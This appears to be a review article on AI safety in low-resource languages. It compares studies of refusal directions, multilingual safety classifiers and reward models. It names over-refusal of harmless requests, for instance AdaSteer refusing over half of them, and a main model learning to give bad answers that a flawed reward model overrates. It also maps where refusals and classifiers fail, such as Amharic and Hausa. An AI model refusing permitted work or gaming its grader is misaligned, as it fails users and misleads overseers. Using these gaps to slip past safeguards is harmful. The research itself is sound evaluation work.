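| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the same data, two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached selectivity scores of 33.6 and 6.8. CAST was no better than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer made them refuse over half of all harmless requests. The new method did better, at 54.5, but selectivity in high-resource languages is about 87, so the method closes roughly 40% of the gap.

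The version trained only on high-resource data made Llama worse, so a developer can't assume that a threshold from English or French will work in Khmer. The local examples fixed this, but Llama still refused only 32% of harmful requests in Amharic and 33% in Yoruba.

The remaining failures have different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them occurred because the classifier labelled a harmful prompt as harmless, so a better classifier would help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt in 68% of the failures, but the model still didn't refuse after the push. Amharic was the most extreme case. The classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, yet the model failed to refuse 52% of all harmful prompts even though they had been flagged. Moving the classifier's threshold can't fix those failures. The model may have recognised the harm and failed to act on it, as the researchers'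 theory predicts, but a model that writes Amharic very badly might also be unable to produce a sentence that the judge would accept as a refusal.

Aziz and colleagues report that the repair did not lower the models' scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is weak evidence against side effects, because scores in the four low-resource languages tested were only between 23% and 35% before the repair, and guessing would give 25%. Such low scores also cast doubt on whether the models understood the harmful requests in any detail.

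The repair did better on IndoSafety, a benchmark that tests less direct harms in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited its prompts, some of which concern local religious and ethnic tensions. The unmodified models refused between 6% and 16% of the harmful prompts. With the repair, they refused between 60% and 89%, and the classifier missed only about 5%. IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so the researchers again used everyday instructions from Alpaca as the harmless half of the classifier's accuracy test.

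### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Alpaca prompts are easy to tell from requests for help with crimes because the two sets differ in subject, vocabulary and length. A model could separate them by whether a prompt mentions a weapon or a recipe. Balani and Panda (2026) replied to Aziz and colleagues on this point in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*.

They trained a logistic classifier on activations from English prompts only and applied it to nine other languages. The first test used harmful prompts from AdvBench, one of the collections that Aziz and colleagues had used, with Alpaca prompts as the harmless half. The second used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests worded to sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. (The study describes both halves as safe, apparently by mistake.) These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

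| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B gave much the same results, including 0.547 for Amharic. The finding of Aziz and colleagues therefore holds for everyday prompts, but with harder prompts the signal is much weaker in Swahili and Telugu and close to useless in Amharic.

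This narrows but does not refute the claim that models recognise harm. The first study used blunt requests for help with crimes, and the alarming topic alone should have been enough reason to decline them. The models had that information but didn't use it. However, a repair that relies only on topic would probably make models decline many innocent requests about medicines, weapons in history or computer security. After the repair, Aziz and colleagues measured a 12.7% refusal rate on harmless requests, even though the harmless requests in that test were easy cases.

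The weakness may not be specific to low-resource languages. Balani and Panda cite Schwarz (2026), who wrote harmless prompts that matched harmful ones in topic and wording. With these prompts, the AUC of a difference-of-means probe, the same kind of measure as the harmfulness direction, fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69.

Poor translation could account for some of the collapse. If an English prompt asks how to shoot a good portrait and the translator chooses the verb for firing a gun, the translated prompt no longer matches its harmless label. Balani and Panda used a small translation model and checked its output by translating the prompts back into English and counting the letter sequences they shared with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored almost the same on this check, yet the AUC dropped by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is decent evidence that poor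 translation isn't the whole cause, but the check could easily miss an error like the one in the portrait example, because the wrong verb might be translated back as "shoot".

The tokeniser may also contribute to the drop in AUC. Among the nine languages, a lower resource tier went with a larger drop even after controlling for translation quality (a partial correlation of 0.70). After also controlling for tokeniser fertility, the correlation fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Fertility was not significant in its own right either, and nine languages are too few to separate its effect from that of resource tier. Fragmentation does not seem to be enough by itself to cause a large drop, since Qwen's tokeniser splits Hindi slightly more finely than Amharic, yet Hindi's AUC fell by only 0.069. As with accuracy, the amount of training text looks like the better explanation,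 but the evidence is weak.

### How much of the English signal carries over

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, argue the opposite, that the safety signal largely fails to carry over from English. Banerjee and colleagues report a similar failure in models' behaviour, with safety fixes made only in English often not taking effect in low-resource languages.

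Oppong and colleagues studied Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took harmful questions from an English dataset called Do-Not-Answer, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers correct the results. The speakers then wrote a second, localised version of each prompt in the wording people would actually use. For a question about opening a fake bank account, the literal Swahili version uses "akaunti bandia" and the localised one uses "akaunti feki".

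For each language, they subtracted the average activations of harmless prompts from those of harmful prompts, again at the last token. They call the English result a refusal direction, but they calculate it in the same way as the harmfulness direction, without scaling it to a length of 1. If r_en is the difference in English and r_ℓ the difference in another language, then

retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

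A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0% the direction doesn't distinguish them on average, and a negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones. At layer 16 the results, with literal prompts first and localised ones second, were:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
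| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%, and half of the values are negative. In Llama, the value is higher for Swahili than for Amharic, which agrees with the refusal rates Aziz and colleagues measured for that model: 38.6% in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic.

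A low retained component could mean that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is smaller than in English or that it points in another direction. Dividing the retained component by the cosine similarity, which the study also reports, gives the length of the difference relative to English. In the four African languages, this was between about 28% and 60%, so the difference did shrink, but most of the loss comes from the change in direction. The models still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Hausa, but along a direction only weakly aligned with the English one.

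Local wording had little effect. The largest change was about 3 points, for Hausa in Qwen, and the literal and localised differences were almost parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand both versions similarly but fail to connect them to refusal. However, some of the similarity is built into the method, because both differences come from subtracting the same harmless average.

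That explanation is close to the one Aziz and colleagues favour. Oppong and colleagues support it with Mistral's answers to a question about finding a buyer for stolen goods. Mistral responded to the localised Swahili prompt by greeting the user, promising to find a buyer and starting a list. In the main text, they present this as a case where Mistral clearly understood the request. But in a note beside the example, the native speaker recorded only limited understanding, and described Mistral's answer to the literal version as a failure to understand.

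Other outputs look more like failures to understand the prompt than failures of safety. When asked in Twi for an offensive joke, Qwen replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. It answered an Amharic prompt in Chinese, and native speakers found that the Ethiopic script in its Amharic answers was severely corrupted. This suggests that Qwen's very low refusal rate in Amharic is partly due to nonsense answers, which would not help an attacker, though the size of their effect is unknown.

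Oppong and colleagues measured refusal without an automated judge by adding up the probability that a model would begin its answer with any of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "Samahani". The average was about 1%. They interpreted this as a failure to refuse in almost 99% of cases, but a model can refuse using words that aren't on the list. When the researchers asked Llama in Swahili to open a fake bank account, it said it couldn't open bank accounts, and the native speakers judged the reply safe. Some of the prompts also hardly call for a refusal, such as one asking whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation.

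### A case in which both findings hold

A high AUC is compatible with a tiny retained component. AUC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless prompts relative to the spread of scores within each group, while the retained component compares that gap with the gap in English. Suppose that harmful prompts in English score 10 on average along the English direction and harmless ones score 0. In another language the averages are 1 and 0, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap in that language is a tenth of the English gap, but it is still twice the standard deviation, so the AUC can be high.

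The gap is 1 in the second language and 10 in English, so the retained component is 10%. The AUC depends only on how the gap in the second language compares with the spread of scores in that language. If the scores are normally distributed, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The difference is positive about 92% of the time, so the AUC is 0.92.

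Now suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. This works well in English, where 5 is midway between the averages. In the second language, a harmful prompt would have to score eight standard deviations above the average for harmful prompts to trigger a refusal, so the model refuses almost nothing. With a threshold of 0.5 in that language, the model would refuse 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 68 points.

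Both studies could therefore be right about a language like Twi, where the remaining signal, 2% to 9% of that in English, is weak but still usable. Recalibration should help there, and more safety training in the language might strengthen the signal.

### The negative values

Shrinkage can't explain a value below zero. Qwen's retained component for literal Swahili prompts is −1.1%, which would put the harmful average at −0.11 in the example and give an AUC of about 0.44. Refusing every prompt that scored above a threshold would then catch slightly more harmless requests than harmful ones, whatever the threshold. Yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above 0.5 for the same model in the same language. The results for Llama in Amharic conflict in the same way.

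The two studies differ in several ways that might account for this:

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Pooled from ten high-resource languages | English only |
| Layer | 15 for Qwen, 10 for Llama | 16 for both |
| Harmful prompts | Mostly blunt requests for help with crimes | Do-Not-Answer questions, some of them mild |
| Harmless prompts | The same Alpaca prompts, translated into every language | Different datasets for English and the other languages |

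The layer could matter for Llama, but layers 15 and 16 of Qwen are adjacent and should give similar results. Pooling ten languages is also an unlikely explanation, because Balani and Panda trained their classifier on English alone and still got an AUC of 0.991 for Swahili in Qwen with everyday harmless prompts. That result isn't conclusive, since their logistic classifier weighs activations differently from a simple difference of averages.

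The harmless prompts are the most likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the rest from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one therefore captures every difference between the two datasets, such as topic, length and style, as well as any difference in harm. Those other differences vary by language and could point in any direction, including away from the English one. Aziz and colleagues avoid this problem by translating the same prompts into every language, although their direction may reflect the topic of a request more than its harm.

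A decisive experiment would run both measures on the same set of prompts. Native speakers would translate harmful requests into Swahili and Amharic, along with harmless requests matched in topic and wording, and check that each translation still fit its label. Researchers would then calculate the English direction and the pooled one at every layer of Qwen and Llama, and report the retained component and the AUC for each. They should also test tokens before the last one, since Balani and Panda cite work by Doda (2026) in which evidence of harm appeared earlier in the prompt and faded by the end. Finally, native speakers would sort the models' answers into refusals, harmful help and nonsense.

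If the retained component became positive and the AUC stayed high on the matched prompts, the negative values would have come from the mismatched datasets, and recalibration would be worth pursuing for these languages. If the retained component stayed at or below zero and the AUC fell to about 0.5, no new threshold on these English-derived directions would separate harmful from harmless requests, and developers would need to train the models on both kinds of request in each language. Balani and Panda's results suggest that Swahili may be closer to the first outcome and Amharic to the second.

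## Safety classifiers in unfamiliar languages and domains

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Amharic, a safety classifier may still block it, but there are good reasons to doubt that it will. Developers keep classifiers small because they have to check every message quickly and cheaply. Most open classifiers have between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Classifiers also learn from a narrow set of examples, and most apply the same threshold to every language and subject.

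Qwen3Guard, a family of open classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, supports 119 languages, but its training examples are concentrated in thirteen. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the 1.19 million examples, and eleven other languages, from Korean to Thai, make up another 46.8%. The remaining languages, more than a hundred, share less than 5%, so for those the classifiers have to rely on what their base model had already learned.

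### From text to verdict

Many classifiers are language models that developers have retrained to answer with a label. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, explain how theirs turns that label into a number. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate a raw score. If z_safe and z_unsafe are the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" as the first word of the answer, then

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

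and the classifier flags the text if p is at least τ, the threshold. Wang and Li suggest values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms.

Suppose that z_unsafe is 2 higher than z_safe for a harmful English prompt and 3 lower for a harmless one. The probability p that the classifier assigns to "unsafe" is then 0.88 for the harmful prompt and 0.05 for the harmless one. If translation into Hausa lowers the difference by 2.5 for both prompts, p falls to 0.38 and 0.004. The harmful prompt still scores higher, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses it, while a threshold of 0.3 would catch it. If the classifier has learned little Hausa, both prompts might score about 0.1, and no threshold would separate them.

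Developers rarely publish classifier scores, but the rates of missed harm and false alarms give some indication of how well the scores rank harmful text above harmless text. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. If both rates are higher in one language than in another, the ranking must be worse in that language, and a new threshold can't fully fix it.

Qwen3Guard has a coarser control than a threshold. It labels a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the operator decides whether controversial texts count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Wang and Li argue that nobody can tune it more finely because it writes its verdict as text. Their claim seems too strong, since Qwen3Guard's weights are public and an operator could read the probability of each label before the model writes it.

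### Seventeen fairly well-resourced languages

The usual multilingual test is PolyGuardPrompts, which has about 1,700 conversations in each of 17 languages, many of them translated from English. About one answer in six is harmful. These are F1 scores, out of 100, for labelling the answers. The last row comes from Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, and the others from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*:

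| Classifier | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Average of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 76.9 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 79.3 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 87.1 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 83.1 |

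WildGuard's training data was in English, so its steep drop in Arabic is unsurprising. PolyGuard-Qwen's training data covered all 17 languages, and it does about as well in Arabic as in English. The Qwen3Guard figures are from whichever mode scored higher in each language, but strict mode alone would still average 77.7. A large drop in performance outside English is therefore avoidable, at least in these languages.

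Lenin and colleagues also list scores for other recent classifiers: 75.3 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, 78.3 for Shieldstral and 80.0 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. These come from a slightly different version of the test, so small differences from the scores in the table mean little.

HaloGuard's score of 83.1 is less reliable. The company that makes it first trained it on just over a million answers in the 17 languages, and it scored 64.9. The company then collected its mistakes on PolyGuardPrompts, generated new examples of the same kinds and trained it again. The new examples weren't copied from the test, but a classifier retrained to fix its mistakes on a test will probably do better on that test than in use. Qwen3Guard's smallest version has fewer parameters than HaloGuard but scored 74.2, above HaloGuard's original 64.9, so neither size nor a million examples in the right languages explains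 why one classifier does better than another.

Unlike the other results in the table, HaloGuard's come with separate error rates:

| Language | Harmful answers missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
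| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |

The classifier misses more harmful answers and flags more harmless ones in Thai and Hindi than in English, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. In Hindi, it missed about 63 of 284 harmful answers and flagged about 182 of 1,425 harmless ones, compared with 13 missed and 67 flagged in English.

None of the 17 languages tested is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure, so the test includes no languages like Amharic or Khmer. HaloGuard already performs poorly in Hindi and Thai, which are in the middle tier.

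### The cut-off in 40 languages

RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts, covers more languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for both of the classifier's modes, which makes it possible to see what the cut-off does. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version:

| Language | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |
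| Indonesian | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Average of 30 other languages | 83.9 | 43.9 |

The F1 gap between English and the 30 other languages is 8 points in strict mode and 31 in loose mode, with the same classifier and prompts. Loose mode flags fewer prompts, so it can't add false alarms, and the drop in F1 must come from missed harm. In the other languages, Qwen3Guard evidently labels many toxic prompts controversial when it would call similar ones unsafe in English. This resembles the Hausa example, in which the harmful prompt still ranks above the harmless one but falls below the cut-off.

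A better cut-off would not fix every classifier. NemoGuard had the highest English score on this test, 95.4, but scored 34.9 in Indonesian and averaged 35.7 in the 30 other languages. The cut-off also matters much less in some tests, such as the answers in PolyGuardPrompts, where Qwen3Guard's two modes never differ by more than 2.4 points.

A shortage of text doesn't explain every language's weak results either. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports weaker safety performance in preliminary tests on Slavic, Uralic, Afro-Asiatic and Austronesian languages. These families include Hausa, Amharic and Javanese, but also Russian and Polish, which have plenty of text online. The developers responded by training their classifier on 25 languages, including Swahili, Thai and Indonesian.

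### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to avoid the high cost of collecting safety examples in every language. They started from XLM-R, an older model trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. They translated one set of harmful prompts into all 100, ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged its activations for each language. They then used an algorithm to group languages with similar averages into eight clusters.

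The researchers chose one or two training languages from each cluster, 13 in all. They call all 13 high-resource, though Aziz and colleagues put one of them, Swahili, in their lowest tier. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe. If the clusters work as intended, training in Hindi should also improve classification in Marathi and Sinhala.

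The larger version of CREST has about half a billion parameters. Bansal and Mishra tested it on translations of six sets of prompts into 11 languages that it had not trained on, and its average F1 ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English. These scores are high, but three of the six sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam2k) contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them.

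These sets do at least isolate missed harm. With no harmless prompts, precision is always 1, so the recall R follows from F1:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), and so R = F1 / (2 − F1).

In Hausa, CREST's F1 on StrongReject was 0.913, which means that it caught 84% of the prompts and missed 16%. The table applies the same calculation to other languages and adds the F1 scores from JBB-Behaviors, which has 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar topics:

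| Language | Average F1, six sets | Harm missed, StrongReject | F1, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 7% | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 4% | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 8% | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 11% | 72.7 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 16% | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 14% | 74.4 |

CREST's F1 of 68.6 on JBB-Behaviors in Thai is barely better than the 66.7 it would get by flagging all 200 prompts. F1 alone doesn't show whether false alarms or missed harmful prompts cause the low score. But the pattern resembles one that Balani and Panda found inside models, where harmful Swahili prompts were easy to tell from everyday ones but much harder to tell from harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

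On blunt requests, CREST still compares well with the models it might protect. The three open models in the study by Aziz and colleagues refused an average of 44% of harmful requests in six low-resource languages. CREST caught 89% of the StrongReject prompts in Sinhala, one of those six languages. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ, but it suggests that a small classifier need not be weaker than the model it protects.

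CREST also handles prompts that mix languages. It scored 92.5 on a set of these, while DuoGuard, a classifier of about the same size, scored 53.1.

Bansal and Mishra then tested whether examples in the target language would help. A version trained on Assamese scored 84.7 in Assamese, and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi version did slightly better than the Sindhi one, 86.1 to 85.6. But the choice of training language still affected the average score across 15 Indian languages, which was 85.6 for the Hindi version and 78.0 for the Sindhi version.

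The training data and the tests in these comparisons were both machine-translated, so classifiers may score well partly because they are familiar with translated English. IndicSafe, whose safety labels reflect local norms in India, is a partial check. CREST scored 84.9 on it after translation into English and 81.8 in the original languages, a modest loss. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, another test of local norms, it scored only 56.8. Bansal and Mishra present that result as a sign that translated data has limits. However, they also gave the test to WalledGuard, which handles only English, so the difficulty probably lies in the subject matter rather than the language.

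### Test sets that disagree about harm

A change of domain can make a classifier wrong in English too. Lenin and colleagues tested the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 on six sets of answers, with the same decision rule throughout:

| Test set | Share harmful | Harm missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 96.4 |
| XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 85.4 |
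| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 7.9% | 27.0% | 83.5 |
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 83.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 21.1% | 17.7% | 81.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 71.9 |

F1 doesn't reflect these differences well. The scores for XSTest-Response and BeaverTails are only 2.4 points apart, but the classifier's rates of false alarms and misses are both about three times as high on BeaverTails. F1 also depends on the proportion of items that are harmful. When few are, even a low rate of false alarms on the harmless items can noticeably reduce precision, and therefore F1.

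A stricter threshold would catch more of the harm in WildGuardTest but cause more false alarms on Aegis 2.0, where they are already far too common. But using a single threshold explains only a small part of the variation in scores, which range from 72 to 96. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each set raised the average F1 by about 3 points. Operators could make this adjustment only if they knew which kind of text to expect.

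The test sets also define harm differently. On Aegis prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B scores higher in strict mode (91.4) than in loose mode (76.0), but on ToxicChat prompts it scores higher in loose mode (82.8, against 68.9 in strict mode). The extra prompts that strict mode flags are mostly labelled harmful in Aegis and mostly labelled harmless in ToxicChat. *YuFeng-XGuard* relabelled data from many sources under one policy, which reversed some labels, and removed conflicting examples, about 10% of the data.

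A classifier's definition of harm can omit some subjects altogether. The Qwen team built a Chinese test of political falsehoods with 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful. WildGuard scored 17.8 on it, compared with 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own test set. That score means it caught at most about 16% of the harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6, but the same team wrote its policy, trained it and built the test. WildGuard's developers might reasonably reply that it was never meant to police political claims.

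The six sets in the HaloGuard table are general collections, and none is specific to medical, legal or financial questions. In those fields, the classifiers' written policies differ enough to change a verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* lists unqualified medical diagnoses, treatment plans and prescriptions as risks, along with unlicensed financial advice and unqualified legal advice. Qwen3Guard's categories include self-harm and private medical records, but not medical advice. If a nurse asks which painkiller is safe with another drug, one classifier might flag a correct and useful answer that the other would pass, even if both interpreted it correctly.

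### Harmless text with alarming words

A classifier that relies on vocabulary will flag a baker writing about cracked pastry or a stagehand writing about killing the lights. Lenin and colleagues found a less obvious cause of false alarms when they tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 questions, each with one safe answer and one harmful answer. The classifier usually gave both answers the same verdict, flagging both for 45.8% of the questions and neither for 40.4%. It flagged only the harmful answer for the remaining 13.9%.

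The classifier's output depended mostly on the question. In its training data, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so it could perform well without using anything after that word. A classifier like this would tend to block a safe answer about overdose limits because the question sounds dangerous.

The developers first tried relabelling about 19,000 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false alarm rate but reduced recall by 17 points, because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. They then generated pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful, with similar wording and length. The final version, trained with these pairs, had a false alarm rate of 14.3% across the six English sets, down from 23.0%, and missed 19.5% of the harmful content, down from 30.2%.

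The company had built its earlier classifier for requests on the same principle. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers gave every category of harmful request a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. On seven English test sets, the classifier missed 9.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard's developers also used pairs, but their example matches a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. A classifier can learn from this pair that the word "make" is harmless, but it can't learn that some questions about bombs are harmless too.

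False alarms of this kind may be worse outside English if other languages appear in the training data mainly to disguise attacks. The classifier could then learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of harm. To prevent this, *HaloGuard 1.0* spreads 46 languages evenly over harmful and harmless examples.

### What broader training buys

A classifier can improve greatly on the kind of data it trains on and hardly at all elsewhere. In an early version of the paired answers, Lenin and colleagues used different models to write the safe and harmful ones. The share of held-out pairs the classifier got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on the six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. They think the classifier had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

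Adding better examples to the original data wasn't enough either. In an earlier round, a classifier trained from scratch on the combined data scored 70.7 on the six sets, below the 72.8 of the uncorrected version. One trained further on only the corrective examples scored 69.1. The developers had much more success averaging the weights of the corrected and uncorrected versions, and the final classifier reached 83.6. As with the multilingual version, the corrections were based partly on failures in the test sets, so some of the gain may not carry over to new domains.

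Other developers try to make the policy adjustable. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe a classifier for the games company Roblox. They point out that conversation about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children, so no fixed list of harms suits both. They trained the classifier on several public datasets without merging their categories, which should teach it to apply whichever definitions it receives.

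A larger general model doesn't remove the difficulty. Nandwana and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts and found that the model missed 9.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the acceptable items.

Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026), a classifier for text and images, takes its rules in plain language along with each request. Its developers showed it the same content under different rules, which sometimes changed the correct label. In tests with changing rules, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. Those tests pair each item with a rule that applies to it and one that doesn't, so they are probably harder than ordinary traffic. Still, a hospital could not safely leave enforcement of its own rules on dosing advice to a classifier that gets a quarter of such cases wrong.

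## Reward models and automated judges

A safety classifier's mistake usually affects only one conversation, but mistakes by a reward model or automated judge have wider effects. The main model learns to produce answers that its reward model scores highly, so it learns to give bad answers if the reward model consistently overrates them. The developer then relies on an automated judge to find these problems, but a judge with the same weakness will also rate the bad answers highly.

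Suppose a reward model processes Swahili poorly and gives longer answers higher scores. Training would make the assistant's Swahili answers longer but no more accurate. If the automated judge also favours longer answers, the developer sees the Swahili score rise and moves on to other problems. On this view, the graders are the weak part of the system, because developers use their scores to train and repair most of the other parts.

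### Pairwise accuracy

The usual test of a reward model uses prompts with two answers each, one of which people preferred. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 50%. If the preferred answers to four prompts score 3, 5, 2 and 1, and the rejected ones score 1, 4, 0 and 2, the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%.

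Reward models are largely free of the threshold problem that affects refusal and safety classifiers, because only the order of the scores within each pair matters. Lower scores for one language could still do harm when a pair mixes languages. If English answers scored 3 points above equally good Swahili ones, training would push the main model to answer Swahili questions in English. This problem wouldn't show up in a test where both answers are in the same language.

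Pairwise accuracy also doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Two reward models might both score 75% in Swahili, one because it makes scattered mistakes and the other because it always prefers the longer answer. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many training examples, but the preference for length does not.

### From M-RewardBench to MR3

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (October 2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH* by translating RewardBench, an English test, into 23 languages with Google Translate. They had people check the translations and removed prompts with several errors or with ideas specific to English. This left about 2,870 pairs per language, covering chat, safety and reasoning.

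They tested 25 reward models, and all of them did worse than in English. Generative reward models, which are language models asked to say which answer is better, lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Models that calculate a score without writing anything lost more than 8% on average, and the worst lost over 13%. The difference is not just a matter of size, as these results for three fairly small models show:

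| Reward model | How it ranks answers | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Writes a verdict | 76.6% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% | Korean, 74.3% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Added scoring layer | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Its own token probabilities | 68.1% | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% |

The largest losses were in ordinary chat. Among the ten best models, the three that calculate a score lost 10 to 21 points, while the seven generative ones lost less than 3. Losses were smallest in reasoning, averaging 2.3 points. Close decisions were hard even in well-documented languages. GPT-4o picked the better of two German translations 95% of the time when one was clearly better, but only 61% when their human ratings were close.

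Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Each example includes a rubric, a written set of marking criteria, and the models learned to copy the reasoning and verdicts of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table compares them with Qwen3, the model they started from, and with R3, an earlier version trained only on English:

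| Model | English | 23 languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reward training | 88.0% | 84.5% | 3.5 |
| MR3, 4B | 89.7% | 87.6% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reward training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 1.3 |
| R3, 14B (English data) | 91.0% | 88.1% | 2.9 |
| MR3, 14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 1.6 |

Multilingual training narrowed the gap between English and other languages for the small model but not for the large one, which gained slightly more in English. Most of the progress since 2024 seems to come from better general models. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in the original study, 83.5%, and Qwen3-14B beats that without reward training. But R3's wider gap suggests that training on English alone somewhat hurts performance in other languages.

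The gains also varied by subject. On RTP-LX, the test of toxic prompts, MR3 training raised the 14B model's F1 from 78 to 90 across 27 languages, far more than the 0.7 points it added on M-RewardBench. Qwen2.5-14B, an older model, scored 91 on RTP-LX without this training.

M-RewardBench includes none of the six languages in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource tier, so a gap of one or two points on it can't be used to estimate the gap for Amharic or Khmer. MR3's training data may also underrepresent low-resource languages. Anugraha and colleagues kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B reached the right verdict under three combinations of English and the example's own language. This filter removes faulty training examples, but it probably also removes many examples in the languages where GPT-OSS-120B performs worst.

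Anugraha and colleagues also used MR3 to label pairs of answers, then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on them with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The model's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 49.1% to 57.3% in English, but only from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages. With labels from another reward model, Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, the win rates were 56.2% in English and 47.0% overall.

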